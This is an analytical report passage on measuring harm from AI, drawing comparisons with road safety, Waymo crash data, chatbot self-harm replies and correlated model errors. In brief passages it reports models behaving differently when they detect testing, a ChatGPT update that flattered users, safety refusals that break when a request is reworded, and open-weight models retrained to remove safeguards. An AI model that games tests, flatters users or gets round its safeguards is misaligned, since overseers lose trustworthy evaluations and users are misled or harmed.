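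Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Amsterdam had spent years building a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and had worked hard to remove its bias against migrants. A live pilot showed that the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and that it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city abandoned it. Few agencies compare a model with their own staff in this way, and fewer publish the results.

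Police use of facial recognition has produced one good set of figures. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in public places. The system raised 2,077 alerts, of which the force counted 10 as false, and officers made 962 arrests. That is about 3 false alerts per million faces scanned, or 1 in 200 alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. In ordinary stop and search in England and Wales, around seven in ten searches lead to no further action. The comparison is rough, since officers stop people on suspicion and cameras look for known faces, but it suggests that officers perform poorly without the system. The force's figures don't measure the discomfort of the millions scanned.

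American police forces publish much less. In January 2025 the Washington Post identified at least eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The number of searches is unknown, so we can't tell whether eight is a tiny or an alarming share of them. The Post could find only people whose protests had left a public record.

### How incident databases count

The best-known general list is the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020. Anyone can submit a news report of harm involving AI. Volunteer and staff editors then decide whether it describes a new incident or one already on the list. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, the database gained 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

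The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run an automated alternative since 2023. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans news articles from around the world, uses language models to pick out those about AI-related harm, and groups articles on the same event. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury or a violation of rights. An event that could plausibly have led to harm is a hazard. Software can scan far more articles than volunteers can, but it has to infer from a journalist's wording whether AI was responsible.

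Both systems depend on the press, which means that their totals are a product of several things:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{harmful events} \times \text{share that reach the news} \times \text{share the database picks up}.$$

The AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so its count can rise when editors become more interested in AI, even if harm hasn't changed. The count can also fall while harm rises, because a type of harm gets less coverage as it becomes common, as happened after the first lawyer to cite an invented case made news around the world. Charlotin's database, built by one researcher looking systematically for this type of error, contained about 640 decisions written in 2025, while the AI Incident Database added 362 incidents of every kind that year.

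The AI Incident Database also counts incidents rather than victims. It lists Robodebt, which had hundreds of thousands of victims, as one incident, and a chatbot's single embarrassing reply can be one incident too. The total number of incidents therefore doesn't measure aggregate harm, which includes the harm to every victim.

Attribution can go wrong even in a small collection of incidents. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief. She said she had not used generative AI for that passage, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence included the case among its 48 documented AI incidents and listed generative AI as the system involved, although its summary mentioned her denial. Lawyers can get citations wrong without AI, but any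 invented case is now likely to look AI-generated.

### Which harms have a usable rate?

Calculating a rate of harm requires a count of harmful events and a measure of exposure, and often only one of them exists. Courts record false citations but not the number of filings that AI helped to write. OpenAI can count the people who ask for medical advice, but not how many of them come to harm. Early American road safety data also lacked a measure of exposure, because police could count the dead but nobody estimated national mileage until 1923. Companies already hold most of the exposure data for AI. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes aggregate data on how people use the chatbot's individual plans, but the data do not link use to what happens to users. Driverless cars are an exception, because their operators report both miles and crashes.

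| Harm | Are the events counted? | Is exposure known? | Is there a rate without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False references in papers | Yes, by estimate | Yes | Yes |
| False alerts from London's police cameras | Yes, by the police | Yes | Only roughly |
| Poor medical decisions by lay users | In experiments | In part | In experiments |
| False beliefs that a chatbot encouraged | From signs in the text | Yes, for Claude | No |
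| Sexual deepfakes | By survey, and once on X | Only on X | No |
| False citations in court | Only those that judges notice | No | No |
| Fraud with AI | Only complaints | No | No |
| Wrong decisions on benefits | Usually after a scandal | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Deaths after conversations with chatbots | Only lawsuits and news | Number of users | National suicide rates |

Only false references have a fully usable rate, though two careful studies disagree on that rate by a factor of 40. The rate for London's false alerts comes close. The medical experiments give a sound comparison, but only for 2024 chatbots and hypothetical illnesses. They give reason to worry about real patients, but they can't be used to estimate how many people are injured. Anthropic's figure for false beliefs could become a useful rate if other companies measured false beliefs the same way and someone followed up with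 the users.

The evidence on deaths is still a collection of cases, some of them detailed and disturbing. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) adds to the concern, because the failed alerts were meant for exactly this emergency. But such cases can't show whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides. Researchers have the best measurements for one of the mildest harms, false references, largely because a computer can check a reference, whereas finding out why someone died takes an inquest.

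## Is harm from AI following the same curve?

Total harm from AI falls only when harm per use falls faster than use grows. If use doubles in a year, harm per use must fall by more than half, and if use triples, by more than two thirds. Road safety never had to improve that quickly. American deaths per mile fell by only about 3.3 percent a year over the long run. An AI company can give hundreds of millions of people a better model overnight, so harm per use could fall much faster than deaths per mile did. A few time series, most of them pieced together from partial data, allow a rough test.

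### Have chatbot errors fallen fast enough?

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked at American conversations in which people seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Because they found no complete public count, they combined several partial ones. By their estimate, weekly American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15 percent of users have such a conversation in a given week, the rate OpenAI reported for ChatGPT, and took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests of successive models.

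On these assumptions, the number of conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and bad replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of bad replies fell from 60 to 33 percent, a drop of 44 percent, which is less than the 67 percent the condition required.

The monthly number of bad replies fell after July 2025, which the yearly totals don't show. The researchers put the share of bad replies at 60 percent through July, 20 percent in August and September, after OpenAI had made GPT-5 its default model, and 8 percent from October, after an update. Applied to a straight-line estimate of user numbers, those shares give about 640,000 bad replies in July 2025 and 130,000 in December, roughly as many as in January 2024. The number of users grew by nearly half over those five months, so the share had to fall by about a third to keep the monthly total level, and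 it fell by 87 percent. At the new share, the monthly total would return to its July level only if chatbots had more than a billion weekly users in the United States.

One kind of chatbot failure may already have peaked, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI's test conversations were deliberately difficult, so 60 percent surely overstates how often ordinary replies were bad. Clinicians who compared the models' answers for OpenAI found a smaller improvement, with the newer model giving 52 percent fewer undesired answers than the older one. That would still satisfy the condition for those five months, though not for the whole year. These figures also measure bad replies rather than injuries. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their inputs, they found only a 59 percent probability that the harm rate fell while use grew.

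The rate of factual errors seems to have fallen too slowly to offset the growth in use. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-5's answers, with web search on, were about 45 percent less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, released 15 months earlier. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled in that time. If each user asked as many questions as before, the number of answers with an error would have risen by about two thirds. A slower version of GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, made about 80 percent fewer errors than its predecessor, o3. A fall of that size could offset almost a fivefold rise in use.

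False citations rose steeply in scientific papers up to 2025 but fell 19 percent in court decisions between the first and third quarters of 2026. The court figures are the better sign of a peak because they record actual events rather than a company's test results, though cases discovered later may reduce the drop.

### How do driverless cars compare with human drivers?

Driverless taxis offer a better test because their operators have to report crashes and one of them, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its researchers published the method in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention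 in 2025, using data from 56.7 million miles.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
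| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The last row is based on three crashes. If crashes happen at random, the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. For all injury crashes, the range is narrower, from 79 to 85 percent. Neither range accounts for errors in the human benchmark, which are probably the larger problem.

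*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the description of every crash and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction at roughly 60 to 76 percent.

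Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but they were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. A careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind, which helps explain why rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The results also vary between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates 76 percent lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, the rate was 4 percent higher. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the IIHS figure covers police-reported crashes, many of which hurt nobody. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the districts where its cars drive most, and crash rates differ a lot between districts.

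### Which human drivers?

Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would show about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 percent. Analysts also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the total mileage of all vehicles makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

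Waymo's benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace the present mix of drivers, but beating it doesn't show that robotaxis are better than a sober, attentive driver. Nobody has good data on how far sober, attentive people drive. The age of the cars matters less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

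Waymo's injury figures look better partly because its cars often drive empty. Nearly half of its miles in California carry no passenger, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Among crashes above a threshold of severity, someone was hurt in 66 percent of those with human drivers, 28 percent of those with driverless cars, and 44 percent of those in which the driverless car had a passenger (Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). Empty cars thus account for about 42 percent of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82 percent. This is a good answer, but it doesn't settle how to measure exposure. Counting only miles with a passenger would roughly double Waymo's injury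 rate, from 0.67 to about 1.3 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities.

### A rising total can still mean fewer injuries

Waymo's crashes are on the rising side of an accident curve. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that its crashes in that city tripled as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Waymo has reported the same advantage over human drivers, 82 percent fewer injury crashes, at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. With a steady rate of injury crashes and over 4 million miles of driving a week, the number of injury crashes grows with the mileage.

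Those crashes are a gross total. Added harm, as defined earlier, is the total minus what would have happened without AI. If every Waymo mile replaced one driven by an average human, the company's cars have prevented about 841 injury crashes. Anyone who counted only crashes involving AI would see harm increase every year even as the roads became safer.

The gain could shrink if cheap robotaxis lead people to travel more. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by over 80 percent to cancel it. The margin is even larger for people who switch from driving to robotaxis. With an injury crash rate 82 percent lower, they could travel about 5.6 times as far before injury crashes returned to the old level. But replacing a train journey with a robotaxi trip probably adds to the risk, however well the car drives.

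### Tesla and the other companies

No other company publishes its driverless mileage, IIHS notes, so outsiders can't calculate how often its cars crash. Jang instead compared types of crash. By August 2026 companies had filed 3,773 reports on automated driving with the federal government. After removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off, Jang had 2,668 separate incidents. Driverless cars had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and few in which one vehicle turned across another's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. These proportions are encouraging, but they don't show how often driverless cars crash, and a fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers could have the same proportions.

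Most Teslas belong in a different category because the company's Full Self-Driving system, despite its name, requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Teslas account for most federal crash reports on driver assistance, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this to the size of the fleet more than to danger per mile.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua report carried by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six cases a Tesla ran a red light and collided with another vehicle. A year earlier the agency had opened a similar investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. In June 2026 it began a special investigation of a fatal Model 3 crash in Katy,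 Texas, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas* (2026). None of these investigations yields a harm rate. The 58 reports could mean that the system is dangerous or that it is unusually safe, depending on how far people drove with it and how many incidents they didn't report.

Tesla has also begun to run cars without drivers. On 3 September 2026 it started commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The agency estimates that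 about 1,000 vehicles are affected, which is too few to show much about serious crashes for some time.

Recalls reveal faults but are a poor guide to harm. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen the warnings its Autopilot system gives inattentive drivers. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles because of a fault that had led to collisions with gates and chains. Tesla recalled far more vehicles mainly because it sells cars to the public.

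### Why deaths take so long to measure

Waymo has driven far enough for anyone to compare injuries, but not deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, set out the difficulty in a calculation for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. If a fleet's death rate is $\lambda$ per mile, the chance that it drives $m$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below $\lambda$, the fleet must therefore drive without a single death for

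$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

At the American rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this comes to 275 million miles. Answering other questions takes far more, up to hundreds of billions. They calculated that the test fleets of the time would take decades or centuries to drive such distances, so test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release.

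At the 2025 death rate, the required distance is 272 million miles, almost exactly what Waymo had driven by June 2026. But that distance is enough only if nobody has died in a crash involving a Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo was plainly not at fault, but the death still counts because the company's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, as they must if the human figures do.

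Human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance at the national average. A fleet that was only as safe would still have a 20 percent chance of one death or none. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare fatal crashes. It can compare serious injuries because they are much more common.

The distance needed depends on how much safer the cars are. If Waymo's true death rate is 80 percent below the human average, the company would have a good chance of proving that its rate is lower after about 570 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, reaching that distance would take about another year and a half. A company whose cars were only 20 percent safer would need more than 10 billion miles.

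### Better models, more serious tasks and harm to bystanders

Harm could fall simply because models improve while people keep using them for the same things. If the estimates are right, the change in models' replies about self-harm is an example.

Improvement can also increase harm, by leading people to trust AI with more serious tasks. Suppose an assistant gets 2 percent of questions wrong, and a mistake costs $1,000 on a serious question and $1 on any other. If 5 percent of questions are serious, the average harm is about $1.02 per question. If a new model halves the error rate to 1 percent, but people trust it enough that 20 percent of their questions are serious, the average harm nearly doubles, to about $2.01 per question.

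Driving shows some signs of this. IIHS warns that supervising a driver-assistance system is monotonous and wears down drivers' attention, and that many trust such systems too much. Drivers probably stay alert when a system errs every day, but may not when it errs once a year. Driverless cars are also taking on harder tasks. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven few miles on freeways, where a mistake at high speed could be much more serious.

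The evidence for chatbots is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which 32 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024. But total use grew at least as fast, so health questions may not have become a larger share of it.

Third, harm may shift to people who did not choose to use the technology, as American road deaths shifted towards pedestrians after 2014. Waymo's record is evidence against this, since its cars injure people less often than human drivers do, and the reduction is larger for pedestrians than for people in general. Deepfakes are much more worrying. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 296 deepfake incidents, adjusting for media attention and the availability of the software. The adjusted level jumped in March 2022, around the time that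 convincing face-swapping tools became widely available, and stayed high for all 43 months to September 2025.

They measure availability crudely, by the number of people who bookmarked the main tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But their explanation for the lack of recovery is convincing. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company could take its whole fleet off the road, but nobody could recall the deepfake tools because programmers had copied them thousands of times. Fewer errors would not help the victims either, because the software is doing what its user wants, and a better model makes a more convincing fake.

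### What would show that a peak had passed?

While use is growing, total harm falls only if the harm rate falls faster than use grows. Mengesha and colleagues sort harms into four classes according to whether exposure and the harm rate are rising or falling. Their class "Mitigating" covers any harm whose rate is falling while use grows, so it includes both the part of an accident curve where total harm is still rising and the part where it is falling.

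News reports can't settle whether harm from AI is following the same curve. Abraham and colleagues compared news reports of driverless-car incidents, collected in the AI Incident Database, with the collisions that companies must report to California. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers used each series to judge whether the harm was rare, expanding or under control, the answers agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. Incidents in the news stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while driverless mileage grew. The fall in incidents per mile, which might mean that the cars had become safer, was not statistically significant.

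Operators of driverless cars could easily supply the missing data. Each would report its miles, whether a human was supervising, and the type of road, and would separate injuries to passengers from injuries to other people. Teoh and colleagues had to read crash descriptions one by one, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

Chatbot companies would have to publish how many conversations of a given kind they handle each month and how many of the replies are bad, graded the same way for every model. Researchers would then have to follow a sample of users to learn how many came to harm, and compare them with similar people who had not used a chatbot. Harm to bystanders would need a separate count, because the companies' records cover only users. For example, researchers could regularly survey people about whether anyone has made a sexual deepfake of them.

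To be convincing, a fall in AI harm would also have to last, unlike the dip in American road deaths in the 1940s. It would have to continue for several years and through several generations of models, while use held steady or grew and the average harm did not become more severe. The estimates for self-harm conversations cover only two years, and the count of invented court citations has fallen for only two quarters.

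## Where does the comparison with cars break down?

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Paić and Serkin (2025) use road deaths to argue that AI needs firm oversight. They point out that road crashes killed 27.2 people per 100,000 in Africa in 2019 and 7.4 in Europe, and they link the gap to Europe's stronger regulation. They don't allow for Europe also being much richer. Even if they are right about roads, the lesson applies to AI only if AI resembles cars in the ways that matter. Some differences make AI more dangerous than the road record suggests, and others make it safer.

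### Independent crashes and shared mistakes

Most car crashes are independent of one another, though an ice storm or a manufacturing defect can cause many at once. Many AI products run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could cause failures in many products at once.

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use AI to check drug doses, and that each hospital's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance on any day of a fault that lets dangerous doses through. On average, one hospital a day has a fault. If the systems fail independently, no hospital has a fault on about 37 percent of days, and ten or more have one on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If all the hospitals share one system that fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 have a fault on the same day about once every three years, and none do on the days between.

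The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but the variance is not. For $n$ hospitals that each fail with probability $p$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them,

$$\text{variance} = n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Here the variance is about 1 when the systems are independent and about 999 when they fail together. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large as when they are independent.

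Expected total harm stays the same only if a failing hospital does the same damage whether or not others fail too. That is unlikely, because neighbouring hospitals can take in patients from one failing hospital but not from 1,000. On the other hand, staff would quickly notice a fault that affected 1,000 hospitals at the same time, and a single repair would fix it in all of them.

Shared mistakes also make second opinions less useful. If two chatbots are each wrong on 10 percent of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1 percent. If they fail on the same questions, both are wrong on 10 percent, and a patient who consults both may be reassured by their agreement on a wrong answer.

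### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong. In a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that pattern holds, better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will be more alike.

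Newer models show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Weak models explain part of that shortfall, but the 15 models averaged about 75 percent, and a majority vote of 15 models with that accuracy that made their errors independently would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

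Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a whole market fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas a standard statistical model built from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. One of the hardest questions in the Colombian test, for example, turned out to be flawed.

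*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three older models to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The measure probably exaggerates what the models share, since two forecasters who answered 50 percent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to an online community of skilled forecasters, but his test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

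Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how to read such numbers. Take two models that are each right 80 percent of the time. If they are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

of questions. But suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model gets 60 percent of the hard ones. The two now match on 76 percent of questions, even though neither has any influence on the other and they have no quirks in common. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in the question sets that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

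They also warn against the opposite error, which is to mistake a blind spot that every model shares for a hard question. This can happen because analysts judge a question's difficulty by how many models fail it, and the existing data can't separate the two. The cause makes no difference to a patient with two chatbots, because both are wrong either way. But it matters when comparing AI use with a world without AI, since doctors would struggle with hard questions too. Researchers would have to give the same questions to people to tell hard questions from shared blind spots.

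### Does a shared model do more harm?

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the worry about shared algorithms to a 2021 theoretical model by Kleinberg and Raghavan. In that model, a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had random and independent preferences, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Presumably some of those applicants suited the job badly, and 20 competent recruiters would have rejected them too.

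Raghavan himself now thinks critics have overstated the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Bias may also be easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one ranking. They take the loss of information more seriously, since several algorithms can detect merits that one would miss, but firms could in principle combine those algorithms into one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

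These reassuring results depend on there being a fixed number of jobs, so that when one applicant is rejected, another is hired. No such limit applies to wrong doses or applied to Robodebt's unlawful debts, and a shared fault in medical advice can harm every patient it reaches. Correlated failure therefore makes AI more dangerous in medical advice and benefit decisions than the road record suggests. In hiring, it could make AI either more or less dangerous.

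### Why a crash test says more than an AI test

A car travelling at 50 km/h has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 100 km/h, so if its cabin protects people in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to protect them in the same crash at 50 km/h. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI tests don't support this kind of inference. Nobody knows which features of a request determine a model's reply, so a good score guarantees nothing about requests outside the test.

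To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests from an established safety test and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only details such as capital letters, punctuation and the polite opening. They gave these to 11 openly available models and had another model judge whether each of the 35,200 replies was a proper refusal. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for one it varied by 20. One model listed suicide methods in reply to one version of a request but refused another version.

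This is good evidence against certifying a model on a single wording, but weaker evidence against testing as such, because a tester can try many wordings and report the worst result. The models were also fairly small. Crash tests miss some dangers too. In 2012 IIHS began running cars into a barrier that struck only a quarter of the front end, and many cars that had done well in earlier tests did badly. Engineers had been able to use physics to generalise across speeds, but not across every kind of impact.

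*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out when a test score supports a conclusion about cases outside the test. In the standard case, the tested and new cases are drawn at random from the same population. This requires no theory of how the model works, just as a pollster can estimate a vote without a theory of how voters think. By the rule that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars, 3,000 randomly chosen conversations without a serious fault would show with 95 percent confidence that the fault rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 1 million would take 3 million such conversations. The conversations would have to come from real use, and the result would no longer apply once people began to use the model differently.

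Most tests don't sample real use. The method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) could predict scores on 35 of 49 tests from models' other test scores, with a median error below 15 percent. Test scores therefore reflect something more general than the quirks of one test, but this doesn't show that they predict performance in real use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that success on tests is often a weak guide to results in schools, clinics and offices, as Bean and colleagues found with medical chatbots. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sensibly proposes judging a test by how well its rankings predict performance outside it.

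Some models can also tell when someone is testing them and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Car software can do this too, although a steel frame can't. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that code on purpose, but a model may learn this behaviour in training without anyone intending it, which makes it harder to find.

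On this point AI is more dangerous than the comparison with cars suggests, because approval before release is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for cars. Stanovsky and colleagues would therefore rely on human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk uses, and on warnings to users for other uses. The audits address the problem directly, but human oversight is less dependable because people's attention fades, as it does with driver assistance.

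### Harms that leave no record

A road death leaves a body, a place and usually a police report, but many harms from AI leave much less evidence. A bank learns of its mistake when its model approves a borrower who then defaults, but if the model refuses somebody who would have repaid, neither the bank nor the applicant finds out. The bank's own data will therefore make the model look fairer than it is.

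Loss of skill is even harder to see, because it develops slowly and shows only when people work without AI. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early findings that dependence on AI weakens critical thinking and makes people accept its answers despite contrary evidence. Researchers would have to test the same people without AI every few years to measure this loss.

The road record has similar gaps. Paić and Serkin note that heavy car use also contributes to obesity and heart disease, which no crash census includes. Road deaths could fall while another harm from cars grew. The same could happen with AI if regulators counted wrong doses and false citations but ignored lost skills and unfair refusals.

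A typical AI harm is much milder than a death, and people can often reverse it, for example when a bank reconsiders a rejected application. Chatbots also save transcripts, whereas cars in the 1920s had no way to record a crash. But road safety campaigns and regulators relied heavily on the count of deaths, so there is less reason to expect AI harms that nobody counts to eventually decline as road deaths did.

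### Replacing a model and replacing a fleet

Safer cars reach the road slowly. If owners replace a fifteenth of the fleet every year, starting with the oldest cars, a feature fitted to every new car will be in a third of cars after five years and all of them after fifteen. Manufacturers also take time to fit a feature to every new car, as they did with electronic stability control. By contrast, a company that hosts a model on its own servers can change it for every user in a day.

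A bad update to an AI model can spread as fast as a good one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse poor decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Few car defects have reached so many people so quickly or been removed as fast.

The time it takes to notice a fault therefore matters more than the time it takes to repair it. The hypothetical assistant that makes 1,000 serious errors a day would make 3,000 if its developer noticed and fixed the problem in three days, and 365,000 if nobody noticed for a year. Rapid repair makes AI safer than cars only if someone is looking for faults and the company wants to fix them.

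Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run a copy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* observes that nobody can contain such a model after its release, and that users can retrain it to get round its safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Abilities that a company now keeps behind safeguards on its own servers may soon be available without those safeguards.

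Someone who runs an old open model to summarise letters has good reason to switch to a better free one, so its mistakes will gradually disappear without a recall, but a fraudster has no reason to give up a copy that works. Mistakes by hosted models are corrected much faster than safety problems on the roads, while deliberate misuse of open models may never be corrected.

### One function or thousands

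Cars all carry people or goods along roads, so one federal agency can write safety standards for all of them, and deaths per mile describes most of the danger. General-purpose AI has no equivalent of the mile. Ten conversations about epilepsy medicine can do far more damage than ten about recipes, even though both count as the same amount of exposure.

An accident curve for AI as a whole would combine the curves of many harms at different stages. False citations in court may have peaked while sexual deepfakes have not. The total could have several peaks, and whether it was rising or falling would depend on the weight given to each harm, such as a wasted hour in court or a child humiliated by a deepfake.

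Governments can divide AI regulation by use, with a medical regulator for diagnostic software and a banking supervisor for credit scoring. That suits products with a single purpose, but it leaves a gap when a parent asks a general chatbot about fever medicine. This is only a partial contrast with cars, because no single body brought road deaths down either. Generality can also help safety, because a developer who makes a general model more accurate can reduce errors in thousands of uses at once.

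### Are aviation and nuclear power better models?

Some researchers prefer to compare AI with industries that regulators watch much more closely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology, several of which also discuss aviation. These works suggest that developers should have to show in advance that certain risks are below a set threshold, as nuclear operators do. They also recommend an independent regulator with technical expertise, and reports on accidents and near misses. One work proposes a version of nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, often limits how much the operator must pay, and requires insurance.

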